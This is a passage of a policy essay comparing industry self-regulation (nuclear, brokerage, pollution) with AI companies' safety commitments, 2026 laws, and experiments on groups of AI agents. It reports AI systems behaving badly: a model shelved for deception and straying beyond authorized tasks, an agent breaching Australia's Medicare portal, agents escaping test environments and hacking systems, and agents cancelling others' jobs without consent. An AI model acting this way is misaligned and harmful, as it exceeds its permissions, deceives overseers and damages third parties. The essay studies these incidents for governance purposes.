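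The strongest pressure comes from the regulator, the NRC, which Rees, quoted by King and Lenox, describes as a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". King and Lenox report that INPO has twice given the NRC its own assessment of a plant, and that in one case the NRC inspected the plant and ordered it shut.

The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows how slowly these pressures worked together. INPO criticized the plant's management for years with little effect. In March 1987 the NRC shut the plant down after finding that operators had slept on duty. INPO's president then wrote to the owner's board, calling the plant an embarrassment to the industry and the nation, and the company's two top executives soon left. INPO's criticism had much more effect once the regulator had acted.

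Safety improved in INPO's first two decades. The NRC counted more than two significant safety events per reactor in 1985, but fewer than one for every ten reactors by 2000. Plants also became more reliable, producing 56 percent of their maximum possible output in 1980 and 88 percent in 2000.

It is hard to say how much of this improvement INPO caused. After Three Mile Island, the NRC rewrote its rules and stationed more inspectors at plants. Operators also gained experience, owners closed some troubled reactors, and plants that avoided breakdowns earned more money. Because every operator belongs to INPO, researchers cannot compare members with non-members the way they could for Responsible Care. The improvement is consistent with the view that inspection backed by penalties works, but the regulator could also have caused most of it.

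INPO has missed serious problems too. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin inner lining. Neither INPO nor the NRC had caught the damage in time.

The institute keeps its plant reports confidential so that staff will speak openly, and in 1992 a federal appeals court allowed the NRC to withhold INPO documents from the public. This secrecy may improve inspections, but it prevents outsiders from judging them. Other industries would find the model hard to copy. In INPO's early years most operators were local monopolies whose prices state regulators set, so they could share lessons without helping a competitor take their customers.

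### Compulsory membership for brokers

American stockbrokers who deal with the public must join their industry's regulator, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). A broker that quits FINRA generally has to leave the business, whereas the investment banks of the previous decade could opt out of the SEC's voluntary supervision.

FINRA is a private organization funded by industry fees and fines. It was formed in 2007 from two older bodies, continuing a system that dates from the 1930s. Thomas (2026) reports in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* that it has more than 3,000 member firms and a budget of $1.3 billion, almost as much as the SEC's. The SEC must approve FINRA's important rules after public comment. Minor changes can take effect at once, but the SEC has 60 days to reverse them. FINRA can fine a broker, order it to repay customers,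 or bar it from the industry for good. The broker can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC and finally to a federal court.

These powers did not prevent some failures. In 1994 two economists noticed that dealers on the Nasdaq stock market almost never quoted prices in odd eighths of a dollar for many leading shares. If dealers use only even eighths, the smallest gap between their buying and selling prices is 25 cents instead of 12.5, and investors pay the difference. FINRA's predecessor was supposed to police these dealers, who were its members. The SEC found that it had not done so adequately and required it to include more public representatives in its governance.

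Bernard Madoff's brokerage was also a member of FINRA. He had helped run the industry's self-regulation and chaired Nasdaq, yet he operated the largest known Ponzi scheme until he confessed in 2008. FINRA argued that the fraud took place in his investment advice business, which it did not oversee. The SEC had authority over that business and had received detailed warnings, so the government was at least as responsible for the failure.

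Ordinary misconduct is a better test of the penalties. The economists Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru examined FINRA's public records on financial advisers from 2005 to 2015. About 7 percent had a record of misconduct, and roughly a third of those were repeat offenders. About half of the advisers who committed misconduct lost their jobs, but 44 percent of those found another in the industry within a year. Customers can search the same records, but firms evidently remained willing to hire many advisers with recorded misconduct. Nobody knows how much misconduct there would be without FINRA, because membership is compulsory and there is no comparable group of brokers outside it.

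A private regulator that can put a firm out of business needs a public regulator above it, for legal as well as practical reasons. In November 2024 a federal appeals court barred FINRA from expelling Alpine Securities before the SEC had reviewed the decision. The court thought that letting a private body close a business without prior government review was probably unconstitutional.

### When companies keep their promises

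The clubs with the most power over their members also had a regulator watching those members, so comparing clubs cannot separate the effect of penalties from the effect of surveillance. In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, Short and Toffel (2010) came closer to separating the two by comparing individual industrial plants under the US Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. They examined which of the plants that had promised to monitor their own compliance followed through.

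Plants were more likely to keep the promise when regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and less likely when they had made it under an explicit threat of punishment. A manager who signs to escape a penalty may do only enough to remove the threat, while one who volunteers may intend to improve. Heritier found something similar in Europe, where the pressure on industries weakened once their promises had prevented legislation. Regular inspection avoids this problem because it continues after the company has signed.

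Plants with a poor compliance record were also significantly less likely to follow through. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation can be useful but cannot replace traditional enforcement. Their finding makes Responsible Care's membership look worse, since the programme attracted a disproportionate number of heavy polluters and relied on them to assess themselves.

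## Promises by AI companies

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, have made public promises about safety since 2023. Like the chemical makers in Responsible Care, they mostly promised to follow broad practices, assessed their own progress and faced no penalty for falling short. Some of these promises became expensive to keep in 2026, and American states and the European Union have begun to replace such promises with laws.

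### From the White House to Seoul

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple the following July. They promised to have people attack their models to find weaknesses, a practice called red-teaming, and to share what they learned about risks with governments and one another. They also promised to guard the weights of unreleased models. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone who copies them has the model.

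The other commitments covered rewards for outsiders who report flaws, labels for AI-made images and sound, public reports on what models can do, research on risks to society, and work on problems such as climate change. The companies said they would follow the commitments until regulations on the same subjects came into force.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies from several countries each agreed to publish a safety framework by February 2025 defining the level of risk it considered intolerable. They also promised not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below that level.

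Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already written such frameworks. They generally work as follows:

1. The company names a dangerous capability, such as giving people with basic scientific training substantial help in making a biological weapon.
2. It tests new models for that capability.
3. If a model has the capability, the company must add safeguards, such as filters on the model's answers and stronger protection for its weights.
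4. If the safeguards are not ready, the company holds the model back.

The frameworks have changed what companies do. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model had crossed its framework's threshold for biological weapons. The safeguards were ready in time, so the company did not have to choose between following its framework and releasing the model. In April 2025 OpenAI had revised its own framework to say that it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

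### How the companies scored

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company has a programme to detect threats from insiders. Two researchers separately answered every question for all 16 companies, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 363 of the 480 answers, and the whole team settled the rest.

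| Company | Share of the 30 points |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% |
| Anthropic | 80% |
| Google | 77% |
| Microsoft | 73% |
| Amazon, Meta | 67% each |
| IBM | 53% |
| Nvidia, Salesforce | 50% each |
| Cohere | 43% |
| Adobe, Inflection, Palantir, Scale AI, Stability AI | 37% each |
| Apple | 13% |

The companies' average score was 53 percent. They scored best where doing well required little of them or helped them sell their products. All 16 described what their models could do. Fourteen got full marks for labelling AI-made images and sound, though many of those 14 did not make models that produce either. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared private information about risks with the government.

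The companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, and 11 of the 16 scored zero. The study's summary gives the average score as 17 percent, but its results section gives 22.9 percent. Only the lower figure is possible, because the other five companies each earned at most two of the three points, which limits the average to about 21 percent.

A zero means that a company had not published enough evidence, and some companies had good reason to keep their security arrangements private. The wording of the commitments also affected the scores. Meta earned the point for protecting children because it works with child-safety organizations, although encryption on its services prevents anyone from detecting abuse. The White House had not set up a way to monitor the promises, and the scores cannot show whether companies acted because of the promises or would have done the same things anyway.

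The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, averaged 74 percent, while the other ten companies averaged 41 percent. Like the members of the routing-security programme MANRS, the Forum's members may have joined because they already took the subject seriously. The commitments also suited them better, since some of the other signatories hardly train models.

Newer assessments have been harsher. In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling and colleagues graded twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria taken from risk management in other dangerous industries. Scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent, and a company that adopted the best practices from all twelve would have scored only 52 percent. In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against the race to build superintelligence, gave no developer more than a C+ overall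 or more than a D for its plans to control systems more capable than people. These grades mostly concern documents and policies, so a company with a mediocre framework might still behave well when it has a dangerous model ready to sell.

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause alone

Anthropic's 2023 framework committed it to stop training more capable models if its safeguards could not keep up. In February 2026 the company dropped its commitment to stop unilaterally. It argued that if careful developers stop while others continue, the least careful will set the pace and the world may become less safe. The new framework separates the measures Anthropic will take regardless of what its competitors do from those it thinks the whole industry should adopt.

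The argument may be correct, but it applies to almost any promise that puts the one company making it at a disadvantage. A promise to pause matters only when the company would otherwise continue, which is also when its competitors are likely to be close behind. The company is then in the same position as the only network to install a filter in the earlier example.

In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of frontier companies wrote that each company and country is "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the automation of AI research. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways for all of them to slow down together.

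On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the non-profit Center for AI Safety released a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". According to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026), the signers accused the company of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organizers also cited the February decision. More than 1,000 people signed within a week. They ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster, so they probably disagreed about what Anthropic should have done.

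Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defends a strategy he calls the "Race to the Top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he described asking new employees to tell the companies they had turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them. He wrote that those companies almost always took more interest in the practice afterward. This market discipline, which comes from job applicants instead of lenders, could plausibly spread practices that recruits can see and that cost little compared with losing a good researcher. A long pause costs far more. Amodei acknowledged that competition also drives a race to the bottom.

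### A shelved model and a delayed one

OpenAI planned to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it in September. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026) adds that the model reportedly showed more deception and had trouble staying within its authorized tasks.

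No law had required OpenAI to hold the model back, so this is among the best evidence that a company's own rules can stop a product. But OpenAI designed the tests, chose the pass mark and judged the result. According to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, the New York Times reported the next day that executives had dismissed safety warnings from staff months before OpenAI's models began hacking outside systems. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. The company reported in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that the new model did about as well as the older GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests.

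Anthropic slowed down at an earlier stage, before training. In September Amodei had argued that AI was increasingly building its own successors and that safety work needed time to catch up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he committed Anthropic to "embedded evaluators", outside experts with nearly the same access as employees, who would check whether the company kept its promises. He compared them to supervisors who work inside banks. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) replied that bank supervisors have an effect only because the government can impose serious penalties. Even that power may not be enough if supervisors do not use it, as with Bear Stearns.

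On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. According to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026), the company wanted time to improve its security and the model's alignment, and no particular incident had prompted the decision. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

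The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. The estimate accompanied a critique by Lifland (2026), *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. The effect can be this small because smaller-scale research continues and other developers do not wait. The estimate depends on a speculative model of how AI will speed up its own development, but a company can delay one product by weeks without slowing the technology much.

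Anthropic also said it would wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it to improve future ones. Amodei wants a law that would make all developers wait 60 to 90 days. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model to estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126. The effect is limited because researchers can keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Both estimated delays are well short of the extra year or two that Amodei had written could greatly reduce the danger.

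Critics disagree about how much more delay would be enough. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, assumed for argument's sake that six more generations of models separate today's AI from the most dangerous kind. With a 14-day wait for each generation, the delays would total 84 days. Lifland wants developers to pause research as soon as possible while the United States negotiates an international slowdown. Amodei rejects a pause because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

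Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading after it announced the slowdown, according to Reuters, cited in Parekh's *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (2026). Investors may have valued the company's reputation for caution, or expected the delay to cost very little.

### The breach of Australia's Medicare portal

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government did not learn of the breach until September, according to *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026). The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

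OpenAI's blame for the delay depends partly on when it discovered what the agent had done, but voluntary disclosure worked badly in this case. OpenAI had promised the White House in 2023 to share information about risks with governments, and it had the highest score in the 2025 study. The promise set no deadline and did not say which government a company should tell if its AI caused harm abroad.

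AI companies, like DigiNotar before them, have an incentive to keep quiet about incidents, because reporting one embarrasses the company while the warning mostly benefits others. There is not yet a public record, like the certificate logs, of what AI agents do on other people's computers.

OpenAI became more open about its agents' misbehavior and had published 19 cases by mid-October, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Fortune, 2026). Most of the incidents had happened in May or June, so other companies and possible victims waited months for the information.

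### The White House accord and the new laws

The White House responded to the year's incidents with another voluntary agreement. On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page accord calling for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. President Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing", Basu reported, while Amodei called it only "a start". Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that officials were considering whether to make the accord legally binding.

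Congress has passed no general law on frontier AI. That may change after Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027, though a bill could still meet resistance from the White House, as Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, explained. For now the states have moved first. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describe the three main laws:

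| Law | Takes effect | Main requirements for large frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers, report critical incidents within 15 days |
| New York, RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Start of 2027 | Broadly similar, plus an independent audit every year from 2028 |

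California's SB 53 makes a company's promise legally binding, because a developer that breaks its own published framework can be fined. But the company largely decides what to put in the framework, and it may weaken the framework later if it publishes the new version and explains why. SB 53 was already in force when Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally, and the law allowed the company to do so.

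The reporting rules might not have helped Australia either. California's definition of a critical incident mainly covers deaths, injuries and signs of catastrophic risk, so a breach with minor effects could fall outside it. Companies also send their reports to state officials rather than Australian ones. The fines are small compared with the money these companies raise. New York can charge up to $1 million for a first violation, and Anthropic had just raised $81 billion from investors. A company may still comply to avoid bad publicity, but the fine would cost it less than even a short delay to an important model.

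The EU has stronger powers. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their developers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Reuters reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, whose agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers think the AI Act's research exemption covers such tests, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026).

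The EU's AI Act still leaves much of the detail to the industry. Developers can follow a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply, and industry representatives help write the technical standards. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt argue in *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) that relying on industry in this way could weaken the rules. They also argue that the split between national authorities and the EU's AI Office may slow enforcement, and that governments struggle to pay for the necessary experts. The EU has also postponed its separate rules for high-risk uses of AI until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system.

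### Licensed private regulators

Several proposals would combine the knowledge of private bodies with the force of law. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) proposes that the government license several private regulators. A developer could choose one and submit to its standards. In return, people harmed by a customer's misuse of the developer's model could not sue the developer for damages.

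Ball would apply the rules to whole companies rather than to particular models. Developers now update models almost weekly, and rules that selected models by training method missed some of the most capable ones once those methods changed. A private regulator could also pass safety information between competitors, who risk breaking antitrust law if they exchange it directly.

The plan has two weaknesses familiar from finance. Developers would choose among competing regulators, much as issuers of mortgage securities chose their rating agencies, so a strict regulator could lose clients to a lenient one. Ball includes safeguards against this, but they work only if the government can tell a good regulator from a bad one. Joining is also voluntary, so a careless developer can stay out, as New York trust companies did before 1907. The protection from lawsuits is meant to persuade developers to join,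 and a developer with a poor safety record would value it most. If the private regulator is too lenient, the public loses the ability to sue and gets little in exchange.

In a passage quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei argued that obeying safety laws should not protect AI companies from liability, and that liability alone is not enough to make them safe.

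### A FINRA for AI

Thomas, whose article on FINRA is cited in the previous section, proposes that AI companies regulate one another. This would solve the problem of companies that don't join, if the law made membership compulsory. But FINRA has thousands of members, and the SEC supervises it. A body for frontier AI might have six important members, each paying a large share of its budget, and the United States has no federal AI regulator to supervise it.

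INPO, the nuclear operators' institute, is a closer model in size. Frontier developers also have some reason to fear one another's accidents, since a disaster at one company could bring strict rules for all. But unlike INPO's early members, AI companies compete for customers, and they would be reluctant to let rivals' experts inspect unreleased models.

### Compulsory insurance

A company can go bankrupt before it pays for all the damage it causes, which weakens its incentive to be careful. Suppose a developer worth $50 billion has a 1 percent chance each year of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $10 billion a year, but the developer can lose only its $50 billion, so its expected loss is $0.5 billion a year. A safeguard that costs $2 billion a year and halves the risk would reduce the expected damage by $5 billion a year but the developer's expected loss by only $0.25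 billion, so the developer would not buy it.

If the law required the developer to insure against the full damage, installing the safeguard would cut a fair premium from $10 billion to $5 billion, making the safeguard worth buying. This works only if the insurer can measure the risk and pay the claim. If the policy covered only $200 billion, the safeguard would save the developer about $1.25 billion, which is still less than the safeguard costs.

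Trout thinks frontier AI could be made safer by requiring developers to carry insurance for catastrophes, but not for routine claims. The requirement would rule out "captives", insurers that belong to the company they insure. Instead, a single specialized insurer, preferably owned jointly by the developers, would cover the few largest companies. It could demand more safety without losing customers to a rival, whereas competing insurers have sometimes underpriced their policies to win business or accepted superficial compliance as proof of care.

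Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risks and might gain from such a law, though it did not fund the research. The harder problem is that there is no record of AI catastrophes to base premiums on, and no insurer could pay for the worst ones.

### The case against regulating early

Zhang (2025), in *Nirvana AI Governance*, objects that advocates of regulation often compare real companies with an imaginary government. He argues that real governments lack technical expertise, collect and process information poorly, and react slowly, while companies sometimes regulate themselves well, especially where users can see the improvement. He also warns that impossibly strict rules make useful products worse, citing a Chinese measure that tries to eliminate every risk from AI-generated text and so encourages chatbots to refuse requests.

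The objection that governments know too little about AI is fair, and the SEC's supervision of investment banks supports it. But companies need the same scrutiny, because a government's ignorance does not show that a developer will spend enough on preventing harm to strangers. Users who would notice a failing spam filter cannot see whether a developer has protected its model weights.

Early rules can also entrench the companies already ahead, because large firms can afford lawyers and auditors and may help write the rules. Ball notes that a fixed technical threshold makes this worse over time, because today's advanced models will soon be ordinary and smaller firms will fall under rules written for the leaders. The American state laws reduce this risk by applying their main requirements to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, but they don't stop large developers from lobbying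 for rules that suit them.

Delay would also make people wait longer for AI's benefits. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If he is right, each year of delay would mean many more deaths. This is a strong argument against slowing medical uses of AI, but a weaker one against auditing developers or requiring them to report break-ins, because neither has to delay research.

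### What carries over from earlier cases

Olson argued that small groups find it easier to bargain, and there are few frontier AI developers. Six companies signed the White House accord, but none were Chinese, and Amodei puts the American lead over Chinese developers at no more than 6 to 12 months. An agreement among American companies would therefore not be enough for a long slowdown, and no common authority could enforce an agreement that included Chinese developers.

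Much of the possible harm would fall on outsiders, as with forged addresses and bank failures. Rivalry makes restraint harder still, though how much harder depends on what the companies want. In this invented example, two developers choose whether to slow down or race:

| Your choice | Payoff if your rival slows down | Payoff if your rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down | 4 | 0 |
| Race | 5 or 3 | 2 |

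If racing against a slower rival is worth 5, a developer does better by racing whatever the rival does, and only a penalty can change the result. If it is worth 3, the developer would rather slow down as long as the rival does too, and proof that the rival has slowed may be enough. Dasdan (2026), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, argues that AI development resembles the first case under certain assumptions about the payoffs. The employees' statement and Amodei's essays fit the second case better, in which embedded evaluators would be useful even without large fines. But a company can say it is willing to slow down whether or not it is, and a developer that expects the winner to gain a lasting lead has payoffs closer to the first case.

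The pace of AI development may be the largest difference from the earlier cases. Mail providers had decades to improve their filters, and certificate authorities and browser makers argued for eight years before agreeing on short-lived certificates. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei wrote that political institutions move very slowly, while AI had gone in four years from barely writing a line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. New York's RAISE Act will take effect about a year after the governor signed it, and developers have released several generations of models since the signing.

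The earlier systems could also recover from their mistakes. Browser makers blocked eMudhra's compromised certificates within hours or days, and Ethereum's developers returned most of the money stolen from The DAO. But nobody can recall a model's weights once thieves have copied them. Amodei feared in September that within 6 to 12 months a badly aligned group of AI agents might be able to take over much of the internet. If he is right, Clark's remark that things get worse slowly and people adjust may not hold for AI. If AI's harms grow gradually instead, developers and governments can learn from minor incidents such as the Medicare breach, as long as they hear about them promptly.

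## Populations of AI agents

AI agents increasingly interact with agents that belong to other people. They share code, calendars and computing budgets, and no one is in charge of all of them. Some writers expect such populations to produce their own order, as Barlow expected of people online, while others expect order only where someone designs it. Researchers have begun to test these expectations in experiments, and since early 2026 they have also been able to observe large open networks of agents.

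### Bargaining over harms

Krier, in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, argues that personal AI agents could make bargaining so easy that people would privately settle many conflicts that governments now settle by regulation. Krier leads a policy team at Google DeepMind but wrote in a personal capacity.

His argument builds on the economist Ronald Coase, who held that a polluter and its neighbours could strike a deal without regulation if bargaining were cheap and easy. In an invented example, a delivery company saves $8 by sending its truck through a street where the fumes do $3 of harm to each of four residents, or $12 in total. If the residents have a right to clean air, the company would have to pay them at least $12 to use the street, so it takes the longer route. If the truck has a right to pass, the residents can pay the company $10 to stay away, which leaves the company and the residents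 as a group each $2 better off. The truck avoids the street in both cases, and the starting right determines only who bears the cost.

Now suppose it costs $5 to find one another, negotiate and enforce the deal. The deal is worth only $4 (the $12 of harm minus the $8 saving), so nobody makes it, and a truck with a right to pass drives through. Economists call these expenses transaction costs, and Krier thinks agents could nearly eliminate them. In his example, the agent of a family with an asthmatic child signals a higher price for diesel trucks, and the truck's agent instantly works out whether to pay this "clean air fee" or take another route.

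If three of the four residents paid $2.70 each, they would cover the company's $8 and the fourth would get clean air for free, so each would rather let the others pay. Krier writes that thousands of agents could form a coalition in a nanosecond. That speed would help them find one another, but it wouldn't change what each gains by holding out.

People can also misstate what a deal is worth to them. In 1983 the economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that when a buyer and a seller each know only what the item is worth to them, no voluntary bargaining procedure can in general guarantee that every worthwhile deal is made without an outside subsidy. Krier suggests taxing people on the prices they claim, which would make exaggeration expensive, but somebody would need the power to collect the tax.

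*The Coasean Singularity?* (Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, 2025) expects agents to lower the costs of searching, communicating and contracting, but also to cause congestion and obscure prices. It leaves the overall effect open. Spam is an example of what can happen when sending an offer costs almost nothing.

Krier leaves several tasks to government. Courts must enforce the agents' contracts, and democratic institutions must decide who starts with which rights. Governments might also pay for agents for people who cannot afford them. He excludes catastrophic risks, such as man-made pandemics, from bargaining because nobody can put a price on them, and he expects the state to prevent them. He is therefore closer to Goldsmith, who accepted private deals within mandatory public rules, than to Barlow.

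### Leaderless organizations and unplanned markets

Xu (2026), in *The Agent Economy*, proposes giving agents much more independence. They would hold money and an identity on a blockchain, hire one another through smart contracts, and vote on common rules in "Agentic DAOs". These would resemble The DAO of 2016 but have AI agents as voting members. Xu expects them to produce "emergent coordination without central leadership".

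But Xu also wants emergency pauses that designated safety bodies can trigger and human kill-switches for critical infrastructure. These would keep people in charge in an emergency, as Ethereum's developers were when they reversed the theft from The DAO. Xu would also limit what agents may buy, because an agent with its own money could hire people to do what its safeguards forbid. Xu recommends that an agent's human sponsor initially be liable for its actions.

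Researchers at Google DeepMind expect agent markets to arise unplanned but do not expect them to be safe on their own. *Virtual Agent Economies*, by Tomašev and others, describes a new economic layer in which agents trade faster than people can supervise. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) warn in *Distributional AGI Safety* that artificial general intelligence, a system able to do any task people routinely do, might first appear as a "patchwork" of specialized agents. To produce a financial report that none could write alone, one agent might find company filings, another extract the figures and a third analyse them. Such a network could become very capable without anyone noticing.

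Tomašev, Krier and colleagues propose four layers of protection: market design, safety requirements for each agent, monitoring, and regulation. Agents would trade freely only inside a market that people had built and separated from the open internet and the real financial system. People would check what agents produce before it could affect either.

### Barter and money

Imas and Krishnan, an economist and a technology writer, tested whether AI agents could organize a simple economy themselves. Each agent started with one good and wanted another. A direct swap works only if each side has what the other wants. For example, one agent might have apples and want chickens, while a second has chickens and wants a toothbrush, and a third has a toothbrush and wants apples. No swap between two of them would give both what they want, but a three-way exchange could satisfy all three.

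Very small groups of agents traded well, but with 8 to 12 agents fewer than half of the trades succeeded. A central planner helped only slightly. Imas and Krishnan then let agents issue IOUs, but the agents never used them as money, even though language models can explain why that would help. When the researchers supplied money and an exchange for bids and offers, the success rate rose to 100 percent. That figure is probably too optimistic, because the exchange had none of the delays or shortages of a real one.

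*AI Agent Economics* (Zhang and Shang, 2026) reports an experiment in which agents created some economic relations of their own. Each world in the experiment held six agents for 25 days. An agent started with 38 units of energy, lost 3 a day and dropped out at zero. It could earn more by solving one of three cybersecurity puzzles available each day. Nobody told the agents to trade or help one another, but in the 12 main worlds they made 86 transfers, including 18 loans and many gifts that kept an agent low on energy from dropping out. There were no transfers in two of these worlds or in a separate world without paid work.

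The agents also held elections. In six of the 12 worlds, the winner assigned the puzzles, and some agents traded votes for access to work. In the other six, the winner had no power and the system assigned puzzles at random. Elected allocators left fewer working days unused, but they gave themselves more of the work, and energy became more unequally distributed. Trade and politics emerged, but the researchers had supplied the paid work, the accounts and the elections.

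### A shared fishery

Ostrom's studies of fisheries inspired a well-known test of cooperation among language models. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GovSim, a simulation in which five agents share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month the agents choose their catches privately, see what everyone took and discuss it. The remaining fish then double, up to the limit. The group can therefore take 50 tons a month indefinitely, but if it takes 60, the remaining 40 grow only to 80. The fishery collapses when fewer than 5 tons remain.

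GPT-4o, the best of 15 models, sustained this lake and two similar resources for 12 months in 53.3 percent of runs. Several weaker models used up the resources in the first month. Communication reduced overuse by 21 percent. When Piatti and colleagues added a newcomer that pursued only its own profit, GPT-4o's success rate fell to 33.3 percent.

In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) tested eight newer models in a harder version of the fishery, so the results are not directly comparable with those of 2024. Each agent needed 7 units of fish a round and dropped out for good if its catch and savings fell short. In some runs, agents could propose laws written as short programs, which took effect if a majority approved them.

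When fish were plentiful, 75 percent of the groups that could pass laws got through all 12 rounds with nobody starving, compared with 52.5 percent of the groups without laws. The difference was not statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. When the supply of fish declined, no more than 5 percent of the groups of either type kept all their members alive.

In the harshest version, the lake could no longer feed all five agents, so the group needed either savings or fewer members. Agents often proposed expelling someone but rarely approved it. In a separate test, one such law passed 8 percent of the time when voters saw who would be expelled, and 55 percent of the time when the expulsion would come later. A starting treasury of 100 units raised the survival rate from 2.5 to 27.5 percent, mostly because agents shared it out instead of expelling anyone. None of the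 eight models was among the strongest available by late 2026, so more capable agents might do better.

### Copies of the same model

People in a group differ, but many AI agents run on the same model and reason alike. In *Theory of Scene*, Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026) had two identical agents collect coloured balls without communicating. If both chose the same ball, neither got it. They kept choosing the same ball because after each failure both changed their choice in the same way. Labelling one "Leader" and the other "Follower" did not help, since the labels did not assign balls to either agent.

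Asking each agent to predict the other's choice reduced the collisions but worked less well when both agents had to pick the same ball. Yuan and colleagues used a prompt that told agents to work out a division of labour from their roles and the task. Across their tests of this kind, the success rate was 99.6 percent with this prompt, compared with 71.1 percent with prediction. In GovSim, the new prompt nearly doubled the agents' harvest, from 207 to 400 units.

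A much smaller difference between agents can also help. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), groups of nine agents shared resources that could complete eight jobs. Groups running OpenAI's Sol model completed 6 jobs on average. The average rose to 7.25 when each agent received a different number in its prompt and fell to 5.12 when all received the same number. Gemini agents also did best with different numbers, while Claude Haiku agents all made the same choice whatever numbers they received.

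### One agent each, or one for everyone

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied agents whose users wanted different things from the same limited resource. It compared giving each user a separate agent with having one agent serve all the users. The table gives results for Claude Opus 5 in three of the paper's four settings.

| Shared resource | Measure | Separate agents that could talk | One agent for everyone |
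|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers' computing budget | Share of the best possible value | 30% | 64% |
| Programmers' queue for adding code before a release | Share of the best possible value | 81% | 92% |
| Appointments at a full clinic | Urgent patient booked in time and displaced patient rebooked | 70.5% | 84.3% |

In the fourth setting, personal assistants arranged a joint meal order or a booking in which one user had made a particular request. A single agent honoured the request about twice as often as separate agents did.

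The groups failed in several ways. As the number of researchers grew from 4 to 16, the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66 to 10 percent. GPT and Qwen agents stopped or cut back other people's jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. Personal assistants often placed an order before receiving a message about the request. At the clinic, Opus 5 agents did better when they could not message one another and relied on the calendar and shared patient notes.

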